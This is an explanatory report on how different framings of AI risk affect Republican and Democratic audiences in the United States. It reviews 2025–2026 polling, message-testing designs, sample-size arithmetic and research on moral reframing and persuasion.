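# How different framings of AI risk land with left and right audiences

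## What a framing of AI risk is, and where Republicans and Democrats stand on AI

A framing is the choice of which aspect of an issue to emphasize. Advocates of safeguards on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can emphasize any of the risks that worry them, from present-day harms, such as lost jobs or a chatbot that hurts a child, to the possibility that an AI system escapes human control and kills everyone. Most research on how people respond to these framings comes from the United States, where framing matters because a major federal law usually needs votes from both parties, and Republican and Democratic voters differ in whom they trust and what they want government to do.

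Political scientists call this kind of choice emphasis framing. Each version of the argument has different facts and different victims. In equivalence framing, the other common kind, only the wording of a fact changes, as when a surgeon tells one patient that 90% of people survive an operation and another that 10% die.

Advocates can frame the same proposal in different ways. For example, a proposal might bar companies from releasing a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at a given time, until independent testers have checked it for dangerous abilities and behavior. An advocate who emphasizes national security argues that an untested model could help a hostile state break into the power grid. One who emphasizes children argues that nobody may sell a car seat without a crash test, and that a chatbot that talks to twelve-year-olds deserves at least as much care. Advocates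 concerned about jobs want companies to find out before release how many people's work the model can do. Those who appeal to human dignity say companies have no right to experiment on people who never agreed to take part. Others fear that people may become unable to correct or shut down a powerful system, and argue that the laboratory is the last place where they can discover this safely. Advocates who emphasize extinction add that if such a system kills everyone, nobody will be left to write a better rule.

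The proposal is the same on paper in all six framings, but the content of the test differs. A parent can't learn from a test of hacking skill how the model talks to a lonely teenager, and no test before release does much for a truck driver whose employer buys the model once it passes. The policy therefore fits some framings better than others.

### Opinion, salience and action

A framing of AI risk can succeed in one respect and fail in another. It may change people's opinions, such as their view of AI testing when asked. It may change salience, which is how important they consider AI compared with other issues. Or it may change their willingness to act, for instance by phoning a senator or voting for a candidate because of AI.

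Polls from autumn 2026 show a wide gap between how many voters want stricter guardrails on AI and how many consider AI the most important issue. In Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), a poll of registered voters released on September 29, 71% preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails. In the election five weeks later, PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving roughly three in ten for all other issues combined. The two results are compatible because voters can prefer stricter guardrails but give more weight to other concerns, such as the price of groceries, when they choose a candidate.

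Opinion on a specific AI issue can also shift while people's general view of AI stays about the same. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports two rounds of interviews with largely the same panel of about 1,300 adults, in February–March and June–July 2026. Between the two rounds, opposition to new data centers in the respondents' own area rose from 49% to 61%, and among Republicans from 39% to 54%. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over ten years went from 42% to 39%, a change within sampling error. A study with questions only about "AI" in general could miss a shift like the one on data centers.

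### Near parity in 2025

People who say AI is not a partisan issue usually start with a survey by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center. Anderson and Bishop (2025) reported in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats felt more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life. Pew surveyed 5,023 adults from June 9 to 15, 2025, and counted independents who lean toward a party as its supporters.

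The partisan gap, the difference between the two parties' levels of support for a statement, was one point in 2025. Two years earlier it had been about 13 points in the other direction, with 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats more concerned than excited. Republicans had also been the more concerned party in 2021, when only 31% of Democrats gave that answer. Democratic concern was rising and Republican concern was falling when they reached similar levels in 2025, so there was little reason to expect the gap to stay small.

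A second survey from that year asked a different question and also found the parties close. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey that asked 2,519 adults how risky AI would be for society. Among Democrats, 49% chose one of the top two risk categories, as did 47% of Republicans. The difference by age was much larger, with 57% of people aged 18 to 25 choosing those categories, compared with 44% of people over 64. The parties were just as close on benefits, with 27% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans choosing the top two categories. (The report's opening summary gives the share of Republicans who see at least some benefit as 84%, but the detailed table adds up to 76%, the same as for Democrats.) The parties differed more on public money, with 54% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans supporting federal funding for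 AI research. Support for industry funding was 57% among Democrats and 53% among Republicans.

Evidence from outside the United States points the same way, but it has limited bearing on the two American parties. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They first asked how far respondents agreed that AI requires regulation. Seeing AI as a high risk and knowing more about it both predicted the answer, but left-right ideology and trust in government did not.

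They then ran a conjoint experiment, in which respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random, to measure how much each feature affected the choice. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, relied on government or companies, and operated nationally or internationally. Proposals aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those aimed at innovation, an effect about four times as large as that of either other feature. Again, left and right did not differ.

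Both results on ideology come from pooling all seven countries. Only 2,012 of the respondents were American, and averaging them with people from countries where left and right mean different things could hide a real split among Americans. Ideology also differs from party affiliation. The study is good evidence that left and right don't inevitably divide over regulating AI, but it can't establish that Republicans and Democrats agree.

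### A gap opens in 2026

By September 2026 Republicans and Democrats agreed less, at least about how fast AI was developing. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults conducted from September 24 to 28 by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC). In the poll, 64% of adults thought AI technology in the US was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

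Earlier polls from the same year help to date the change. YouGov's weekly poll with *The Economist* (2026) found on May 9 to 11 that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said "too fast". Three weeks later, with a slightly different question, YouGov (2026) found 71% and 66%. In July it found 68% and 56%. The early May question is the closest match to AP-NORC's, and between those two polls the Democratic share did not change while the Republican share fell by 14 points. Some of that fall may come from differences in method, since YouGov surveys volunteers and AP-NORC uses a randomly recruited panel, and results for party subgroups can vary by several points from poll to poll. But the direction is consistent, and a question about seriousness showed a similar gap between the parties. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), conducted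 September 18 to 21, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

National totals don't show this movement. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, found that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in Pew's latest update, about the same share as a year earlier.

One plausible cause is President Trump. He argued publicly against slowing AI development, saying China would gain, and Republican voters may have followed him. The timing fits, but such polls cannot separate his influence from that of other events that summer.

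The parties were closer on goals. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story on the AP-NORC poll, reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with countries such as China. Similar shares of both parties gave high priority to human control, workers and innovation. Republicans cared more about economic growth and foreign competition, and Democrats cared more about environmental harm.

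How divided the parties look therefore depends heavily on the question. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked one sample many questions, which removes differences between pollsters. The figures below are from June–July 2026, except the China figure, which is from February–March. "Harm" means respondents expected a negative impact over the next ten years.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
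| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm to the US overall | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| Harm to US competition with China | 47% | 40% | 7 |
| Harm to children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 |
| Harm to privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| Harm to accuracy of online news | 57% | 45% | 12 |
| Opposes new data centers nearby | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| Harm to employment and jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| Harm to the environment | 58% | 37% | 21 |
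| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |

The sample had roughly 640 Democrats and 515 Republicans, so a gap of less than about seven points could be chance. The two parties' overall views of AI are therefore similar. They differ most on what the government has done about AI, but even there a majority of Republicans wanted it to do more. These results don't show which arguments persuade people, since someone can expect AI to destroy jobs and still be unmoved by an advertisement about it.

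### What is left for a framing to do

Majorities in both parties already want more regulation and agree that humans should stay in control, but framing could still matter, partly because the two groups may respond differently to the same argument. For example, support for regulation could start at 60% in both parties, then shift by different amounts or in different directions when people hear that AI threatens national security. The parties' supporters also bring different attitudes to any concrete proposal.

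Trust in government is the clearest of these, and Democrats have recently become the less trusting party. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, asked 5,119 adults in February 2026 how confident they were in the US government to regulate AI effectively. They found that 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans had little or no confidence, compared with 54% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans in 2024. In between, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. The parties had similar views of AI companies in 2024, but in the 2026 survey, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans doubted that the companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

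Federal testing of frontier models would now be run by an administration that most Democrats distrust. That distrust need not make them oppose testing. Democrats doubt the government's competence more than Republicans do, but they are also more likely to tell the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government has done too little, so their low confidence may reflect frustration with inaction as much as opposition to rules. Still, audiences will react differently to the word "federal" in a message depending on who is president.

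People who agree on a danger can also disagree about the remedy. In December 2025, eight in ten voters in a Fox News poll favored careful development of AI, but they split almost evenly over who should oversee it, with 28% choosing the technology industry itself, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. Only 11% chose the president. Someone whom an advocate has persuaded that AI is dangerous may therefore still support voluntary standards.

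Neither party has a clear advantage with voters on AI. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% of adults chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. A Quinnipiac University poll that same month had Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%, while *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. Differences in question format probably explain some of the spread. Still, the disagreement over who leads suggests that many voters have no settled party line on AI, which makes it easier for a message to raise the issue's salience or connect it to something they already care about.

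Opponents of safeguards have just as much room to sway opinion. Outside a survey, people hear arguments for safeguards along with the replies to them, and the most prominent reply is that caution lets China win. In *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, Goddard (2026) quoted a September 2026 Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents were divided over whether to slow down if that meant falling behind. Trump's voters were especially likely to value keeping the lead, and Trump himself makes that case to them.

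## How a message test works and what it can show

A message test is any study in which researchers show people messages and measure how they respond. Researchers use these tests to find out whether an argument changes minds, but of the five designs, only the randomized experiment directly measures a change in opinion. In the other four, people agree or disagree with a statement, choose between two positions, pick the best and worst of several messages, or turn a dial as they listen.

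### Comparing a message with a control

In a randomized experiment, chance decides who sees the message. Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 people and show a random half of them a paragraph about a hostile state using an untested AI model to attack the power grid. The other half, the control group, sees nothing. Everyone then answers the same question about whether the government should require testing. The two halves are alike on average in age, party and news habits, so any difference in their answers beyond chance comes from the paragraph. This difference is the treatment effect:

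treatment effect = average answer under the message − average answer under control

For a yes/no question, the average is simply the share who say yes. To compare the parties, researchers work out the effect within each one and subtract:

difference in effect by party = effect among Republicans − effect among Democrats

If the paragraph raises support from 60% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 77% among Democrats, its effects are 8 and 2 points, and the difference in effect by party is 6 points. The partisan gap in support is a separate measure, which is 15 points without the message and 9 points with it.

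*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three such experiments, which the FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies public communication, ran with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. People in the message groups had to keep a short text about AI and bias on screen for at least 30 seconds. The control group went straight to the questions, so part of any effect could come from spending half a minute thinking about AI, whatever the text says. A control group that read something neutral about AI would remove this ambiguity.

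The typical error in comparing the parties is to conclude that a message works on one but not the other because only one effect is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. In the invented example, with 500 people in each of the four groups, the 8-point effect among Republicans is significant and the 2-point effect among Democrats is not. But the 6-point difference between those effects has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the data are compatible with no difference between the parties. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this mistake among the reasons so many small studies appear to find differences between groups.

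Pollsters often ask people directly whether a message changed their minds, which is cheaper than running a message test. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, documented nearly 200 such questions in American polls from 2017 and 2018. In one, a pollster asked Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against underage women made them more or less likely to support Roy Moore, a Republican candidate for the Senate, and 29% said "more likely". Graham and Coppock argue that these voters mostly meant they supported Moore anyway. When Graham and Coppock let people state their opinion first, reports of change became much less exaggerated.

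A recommended method is to ask people for their current view and then for the view they would have held without the information. SurveyMonkey's *How to Ask About Attitude Change* reports that, in a test using news of a COVID variant, 17% of people came out as more concerned with this method, compared with 39% when the question asked about change directly. So if a poll finds that 60% are "more likely" to support AI rules after hearing about job losses, many of them may have supported the rules all along. Even the recommended method relies on people's beliefs about their own minds, which can be wrong.

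### How many people a test needs

The main practical limit on randomized tests is their size. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, sets out the arithmetic ("interaction" is the statistical term for a difference in effect between groups). It starts from the standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies by chance from one sample to another. Let N be the total number of people, half of them in each arm of the experiment, and let σ be the standard deviation of their individual answers. Each arm's average then has a variance of σ²/(N/2), and the variances add when researchers subtract one average from the other:

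standard error of the treatment effect = √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

Comparing two equally large parties means working with four groups of N/4 people:

standard error of the difference in effect by party = √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

For a yes/no question with support near 50%, σ is 0.5, so the standard errors are about 1/√N and 2/√N.

By convention, a result is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Researchers usually want 80% power, which is an 80% chance of passing that threshold when the effect is real. The true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, because an effect of exactly 1.96 would pass only half the time. To detect an effect of 5 percentage points, the sample must be (2.8/0.05)², or about 3,100 people. To detect a 5-point difference between the effects in the two parties, it must be (2 × 2.8/0.05)², or about 12,500.

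| People in the test | Smallest overall effect detectable with 80% power | Smallest difference by party detectable with 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 8.9 points | 17.7 points |
| 3,100 | 5.0 points | 10.1 points |
| 12,500 | 2.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 50,000 | 1.3 points | 2.5 points |

A test with about 1,000 people, a common sample size for a poll, can show very little about whether a message works better on one party. If the message's effect on the two parties truly differed by 5 points, the test would have only about a 12% chance of detecting the difference. If it did detect one, it would exaggerate its size, because with 1,000 people a difference has to reach about 12 points to count as significant.

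The last row of the table corresponds to Gelman's factor of 16, which assumes that the difference between two groups is typically half the size of the overall effect. A message that moves people by 5 points on average might move one party by 6.25 and the other by 3.75, and detecting that 2.5-point difference would take about 50,000 people. The actual difference could be larger or smaller than Gelman assumes. If a framing moved Republicans by 10 points and Democrats not at all, the difference would be twice the overall effect, and about 3,100 people would be enough to detect either the difference or the overall effect. Small tests can therefore rule out very lopsided framings but are too small to rank framings that appeal somewhat more to one side.

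Real tests usually need more people than the formulas indicate, because the parties are rarely equal in size, some respondents belong to neither, and each additional message needs its own group. The FrameWorks Institute's largest wave had 3,379 people, split among several messages and a control. Averaging several related questions into one score, as FrameWorks did, recovers some of the lost precision by reducing noise.

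### Agree/disagree items

Many published figures on AI messages come from ordinary polls with no control group. In an agree/disagree item, people read a statement, such as "AI companies should have to prove their products are safe," and say whether they agree. The result is the share who agree when asked, which doesn't show how many would have raised the idea themselves, how much they care about it, or whether the statement persuaded anyone.

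Agree/disagree items inflate support because some people tend to agree with whatever they read, especially if they have no firm view. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* notes that this tendency, called acquiescence bias, is stronger among people with less education and information, and when an interviewer is present. If one party's supporters have less formal education on average, these items can create a partisan gap or hide one.

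YouGov measured how question wording biased answers in Britain by randomly assigning people to different versions of a question about helping Ukraine. When it asked whether they agreed that the government was not doing enough, 22% agreed. When it asked whether they agreed or disagreed, 24% agreed. When it offered "too little", "too much" and "about the right amount" as answers, only 17% chose "too little".

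Including a reason in the statement can shift answers far more. In a second experiment, YouGov asked about leaving the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty few Britons have strong views on. With a neutral question, 20% wanted to leave. That rose to 38% when people were asked whether they agreed that Britain should leave to better control who enters the country. Support for staying rose from 48% with the neutral question to 61% with a statement that Britain should stay to protect human rights. Net support for leaving differed by 37 points between the two slanted statements.

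This experiment is a message test because YouGov assigned the wordings at random. Most polls use only one wording, so nobody can tell how much of the support comes from the reason included in the question. People often mistakenly quote the level of support in such a poll as public demand for a policy.

Sponsors of AI polls often want a particular result, and they choose the wording. The AI Policy Institute, a group that favors stronger AI rules, asked about federal testing in a June 2026 poll. It first told respondents that government experts were already working with major companies to test advanced models, and that the tests would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks (AIPI, 2026). It then presented the supporters' case. Even if a pollster gives opponents equal space after an introduction like this, respondents have just read about bioweapons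 when they answer. Their answers are useful evidence of how voters respond to a national security framing, but a weaker guide to what voters think before anyone makes the case.

Earlier questions can similarly influence answers. In December 2008, Pew Research Center found that 88% of people it had just asked about President Bush were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 78% of those it had not.

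Very high support also leaves a message little room to show an effect. If 95% of people back a policy, even a perfect message can add only 5 points. A message that wins over a fifth of the remaining people adds 1 point, and a randomized test would need roughly 15,000 people to detect it. High support in one party can also produce a false difference between the parties. Suppose 95% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans support a rule, and a message persuades a fifth of the unconvinced in each party. Support rises by 1 point among Democrats and 6 among Republicans, so the message seems to suit Republicans better even though it was equally persuasive to both. Researchers can partly avoid these problems by asking about a tradeoff, such as whether people would accept slower economic growth in return for the rule.

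### Forced choice

A forced-choice question makes people pick between two stated positions, so they can't simply agree with everything. Pew Research Center considers this better practice than asking whether they agree or disagree with a statement. The answers show which position people prefer when they see both, but not how strongly they prefer it or which argument changed their minds.

In December 2025, Blue Rose Research asked 6,265 people to choose between two statements about price controls, and it later included the results in a presentation on AI and politics (Blue Rose Research, 2026). The first statement said that big corporations raise prices unfairly and the government should step in, and the second said that companies should be free to set prices and controls would make things worse. Respondents preferred the first by 56% to 22%, with the rest unsure, and even Trump voters preferred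 it by 44% to 31%.

However, each option combines a view of corporations with a view of price controls, so someone who resents the corporations but doubts the controls has no accurate answer except "not sure". The typical error would be to read the 56% as support for price controls. An AI question that pairs "tech billionaires are gambling with our future" with a licensing scheme would have the same flaw.

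The result also depends on the alternative offered. In January 2002, Pew asked whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and respondents chose domestic policy by 52% to 34%. When Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", 52% chose the war on terrorism and 33% chose domestic policy. Similarly, AI safety may poll quite differently against "innovation" than against "beating China".

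### MaxDiff

In a MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling) survey, people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling message from a small set. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test 18 messages about AI risk on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages.

MaxDiff is an efficient way to compare many messages. If someone picks A as best and D as worst from a set of four, researchers learn the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except B and C, according to *The MaxDiff System Technical Paper* (2020) from Sawtooth Software, which sells MaxDiff software. The method also avoids a weakness of rating scales, on which some people give nearly everything a high mark.

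The simplest score is:

MaxDiff score = (times picked best − times picked worst) / times shown

If a message appears four times and is picked as "best" twice and "worst" once, its score is (2 − 1)/4, or 0.25. Scores range from −1 to 1, and analysts often multiply them by 100. Analysts may fit a statistical model instead, but according to Sawtooth Software's *Counting Analysis*, simple counts should give very similar results when the design is balanced, meaning that every message and every pair of messages appears equally often.

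Each question produces one "best" and one "worst", so the two totals are equal across the survey. If all messages appear equally often, their scores must average zero, however persuasive the messages are. The scores therefore rank the messages against each other but cannot show whether any of them persuades people. A message can score above zero in a set of eighteen weak messages, or below zero in a set of eighteen strong ones.

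A low rank doesn't show that a message failed, though it is often read that way. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about jobs ranked highest and those about existential risk lowest. They call the existential risk messages ineffective, but without a control group they can't tell whether reading about extinction made people more or less willing to act.

Comparing parties is also difficult because the scores average zero within each party. If a message about weapons scores 0.3 among Republicans and 0.1 among Democrats, Republicans found it more convincing relative to the other messages than Democrats did. Democrats might still find it more convincing in absolute terms if they found all the messages convincing. Inattentive answers make this worse, since people who click at random pull their group's scores toward zero. Sawtooth's remedy is to ask respondents after each set whether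 all, some or none of the items matter to them, which gives the scores a fixed reference point. However, people who tend to be positive about everything can distort the comparison again.

A MaxDiff score also rests on people's judgment of which message is compelling, and people judge this poorly. In persuasion research, the message people rated as more effective has actually been more effective only slightly more often than chance would predict. Experiments that measure attitudes are a better guide. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, a comparison of effects from 317 studies, found that messages' relative effectiveness was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behavior. A randomized test can therefore help to choose between messages even if it doesn't measure behavior.

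Inattentive or fraudulent respondents can distort both MaxDiff surveys and online experiments. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* traced one puzzling result to such respondents in an online panel, and concluded that attention checks did not fully solve the problem. Trippenbach and colleagues recruited through five panel providers. FrameWorks also used a commercial panel, and removed people who answered too fast, gave every item the same rating or wrote nonsense.

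### Dial tests

In a dial test, members of a focus group listen to a script and turn a dial up or down to show their approval from moment to moment. Researchers can then see which sentences pleased, bored or annoyed them, and participants often explain why in a discussion afterward. This helps researchers find confusing phrases and implausible claims before anyone pays for a larger study. But a favorable reaction to a line doesn't show that it changed anyone's opinion, because people may turn the dial up for something they have always agreed with.

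The groups are also too small to represent a party, and listeners can influence one another once they start talking. A common mistake is to compare two rounds as if they were an experiment. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) credits a rewritten script with a "sizable persuasive effect" in August, after an earlier version had failed to convince conservatives about catastrophic risks. The rewrite may well have helped, but the company reported no control group that heard the old script in August, so the improvement could partly reflect different participants, news between the rounds or other edits to the script.

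### Whether an effect lasts and survives a reply

FrameWorks measured opinions right after people had read a message. A campaign needs the effect to last until a vote, and effects can fade at different speeds. In 1988, the psychologists Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues distinguished several patterns, including simple decay, in which a message shifts opinion and the shift then shrinks. In another, the relative sleeper effect, a message typically from a highly credible source starts strong and fades, while one from a less credible source starts weaker but fades less or not at all. A test that stops on the first day would make the message from the credible source look stronger, even if its advantage is gone a month later.

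Opponents will also reply to a message, and a single added consideration can change people's views substantially. In Pew's polling in January 2003, before the Iraq war, 68% of Americans favored military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule, but only 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Similarly, a message about AI safety may do well alone and badly once people hear that China won't slow down. A test of how well a message holds up needs a strong reply to be informative. Engagious played its groups an opposing script, but the script's claims of miraculous progress were easy to disbelieve, and some conservative men raised the harder objection about China themselves.

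A stronger design would randomly divide people into four groups. One would see the safety message, one the reply, one both and one neither. The useful comparison is then between the people who see both and those who see only the reply:

effect under competition = average answer with both messages − average answer with the reply alone

If the safety message raises support by 8 points on its own but by only 1 point when people also see an opposing message, the opposing message cancels most of its effect. Interviewing the same people again a few weeks later would show how much of either effect remains. Because each comparison uses only two of the four groups, detecting a 5-point effect would take about 6,300 people in total, and detecting a 5-point difference in the effect between the parties would take about 25,000. If a third of them dropped out before the second interview, the researchers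 would have to start with 50% more people to have enough left.

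## Whether matching a message to an audience's politics makes it more persuasive

Larger, more recent experiments have mostly found that an argument moves Republicans and Democrats by similar, small amounts. Many advocates assume that the two parties need different arguments for the same policy, and in some early experiments arguments did work much better when they matched the audience's moral values. Most of this research concerns issues other than AI, such as same-sex marriage and climate change.

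### Moral reframing

Moral reframing means arguing for a position in terms of values the audience already holds. Its best-known proponents, Matthew Feinberg of the University of Toronto and Robb Willer of Stanford University, draw on moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In surveys, liberals give more weight than conservatives to care and fairness, and less to the other three. Feinberg and Willer therefore argue that an appeal to equality does little to persuade conservatives, who might accept the same policy if someone made a patriotic case for it.

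People rarely appeal to the other side's values unprompted. Feinberg and Willer asked 93 liberals to write a few sentences to persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, and offered successful writers entry into a $50 draw. Only 9% appealed to conservative values, while 74% appealed to liberal ones. About a third contradicted conservative values, for instance by telling readers that their religion should play no part in the law. Conservatives writing to liberals did no better.

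Feinberg and Willer tested reframing by randomly assigning 261 volunteers from a university alumni pool to read one of three short articles. One argued for same-sex marriage on grounds of fairness, one described same-sex couples as proud and patriotic Americans, and one, the control, told the history of skiing. Participants then answered six questions about same-sex marriage on a 1-to-5 scale. Among conservatives, support was 0.52 points higher with the patriotic article than with the skiing article, and 0.58 points higher than with the fairness article. The fairness article had no detectable effect on them. Liberals were 0.44 points more supportive after the fairness article than after the patriotic one. Stanford News (2015) describes similar results when the researchers tried to persuade conservatives to support national health insurance, and liberals to support military spending and English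 as the official language.

Half a point is about 13% of the scale, which is a very large effect for one short article. The estimate is also imprecise. The articles averaged fewer than 90 readers each, and the 95% confidence interval for the patriotic article's effect ran from 0.02 to 1.02. Feinberg and Willer estimated the effect on conservatives for someone one standard deviation to the right of their sample's average. That person would score only 4.9 on a seven-point scale where 4 is moderate, so the experiment is weak evidence about committed Republicans.

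### Attempts to repeat the result

Most replications have used environmental messages, with mixed results. Feinberg and Willer reported in 2013 that conservatives responded better to a message about pollution as a threat to purity than to one about harm, and a later study in Turkey found something similar. But *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?* (Kim, Hammond and Milfont, 2023) tested separate loyalty, authority and purity messages on 705 American adults. It found no evidence that any of them narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives more than an ordinary environmental message did. Unclear wording probably wasn't the reason, since about two-thirds of readers in a pilot study correctly identified the value behind each message. *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism* (Voit, Twardawski and Fischer,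 2026) also failed to reproduce a well-known 2016 result with patriotic appeals in two studies.

Reframing has worked better at raising support for candidates. *Moral reframing increases support for economically progressive candidates* (2023) reports two experiments with 4,138 people in total. A fictional presidential candidate won more support by presenting a left-wing economic program in terms of patriotism, family and tradition than in terms of equality and social justice. The gains came from conservatives and, unexpectedly, moderates.

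One reason for the mixed record may be that party is a poor guide to a person's values. *Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 3,455 people. Most liberals and most conservatives had the same top moral value, care and compassion. Climate messages that matched a person's own top value did modestly better across the political spectrum, while messages that assumed the wrong value backfired among moderates and conservatives. These results suggest that a message about purity or patriotism would not match the top value of most Republicans.

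### Similar effects across parties

The main challenge to tailoring is the political scientist Alexander Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel* (2021), which draws on 23 survey experiments to argue that opposing groups respond to the same information in the same direction and by about the same amount. A typical op-ed or video moves opinion by around five percentage points, and a third to a half of the effect remains ten days later. Coppock accepts that effects sometimes differ in size between groups, but found no message that persuaded one group and pushed another away.

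One of these experiments, in Coppock, Ekins and Kirby's *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, used an op-ed by Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, in favor of a flat tax. On a seven-point scale, reading it raised support for the tax by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats in an online sample, and by 0.52 and 0.29 in a sample of policy professionals. Both parties moved toward Paul in each sample, but Republicans moved about twice as far. The difference in the online sample is about 2.4 standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Republicans may have moved further partly because the op-ed identified Paul as a Republican. "Parallel" therefore means that both groups move in the same direction, but not always equally far. The political scientist John Sides made a similar objection in Coppock, Mutz and colleagues' *Conversation Among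 Critics* (2023), asking whether persuasion is still parallel if one party moves two or three times as much as the other.

The most direct large test of the two views is *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), which Feinberg and Willer both worked on. It tested ten messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the effects varied little by party. None increased donations to environmental causes.

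According to a summary of the megastudy on Fabio Giglietto's website, 12 of 90 tests for differences between the parties were significant, compared with the four or five expected by chance. The summary also lists a purity message as raising concern about climate change the most, by about 2.5 points. So a message designed for conservatives can also work well on the general public.

A separate test of 17 interventions supports moral reframing more strongly. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) reports that a message about the purity and sanctity of the land motivated Republicans to take financial action, such as donating. But a message with no conservative slant, which told people that collective action works and feels good, also succeeded with Republicans.

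### Changing the argument or customizing it

Advocates could also replace their main argument with one that appeals more to everybody. Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, tested this in two experiments with almost 1,700 Americans. They compared the usual case for climate policy, that it reduces the risks of climate change, with arguments about the economy, community spirit and health. None of the alternatives did significantly better, and Climate Home News quotes their advice that policymakers should keep "a strong focus" on climate risk.

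The experiments rule out a dramatic gain from changing an argument's subject, but they were too small to rule out a modest one. Even if each argument had a quarter of the combined sample, a comparison between two of them would involve only about 830 people. For a yes/no question, that is enough to reliably detect a difference of about 10 percentage points, but not one of 3 or 4.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, took customization much further by having the language model GPT-4 write a message for each person. They ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 people and another on politics in school classrooms with 1,819. The model argued against each participant's existing view. Neutral participants were supposed to get an argument for either side, but a programming error in the immigration study gave them all the pro-immigration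 one. Some participants read a generic argument, and others read one tailored to their age, religion, job, party, ideology and other characteristics. Two more groups had a six-turn conversation with the model, which either argued with them directly or asked questions designed to help them persuade themselves. Control groups read or chatted about board games.

Most of the treatments moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with the control. The tailored message did no better than the generic one, and the conversations had no clear added effect. Each condition had only about 300 people per experiment, but Argyle and colleagues asked the same policy questions before and after the message, which removes much of the noise. They calculate that they could have detected differences between treatments of about 1.5 to 2 points. Tailoring could still have added a point, or worked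 better with information the model didn't have. A message from a friend who knows the person well also differs from a paragraph based on their survey answers.

### Why good messages are hard to predict

Some messages work better than others, but nobody has found a reliable way to predict which will do best. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through Swayable, a company that tests advertisements. The experiments tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 respondents. The dataset includes every experiment, so campaigns could not leave out ads that failed.

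| Election | Average effect of an ad on vote choice | Standard deviation of true effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018, below the presidential level | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 2020, below the presidential level | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

(The 1.4 is from *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. The article's text gives 1.5.)

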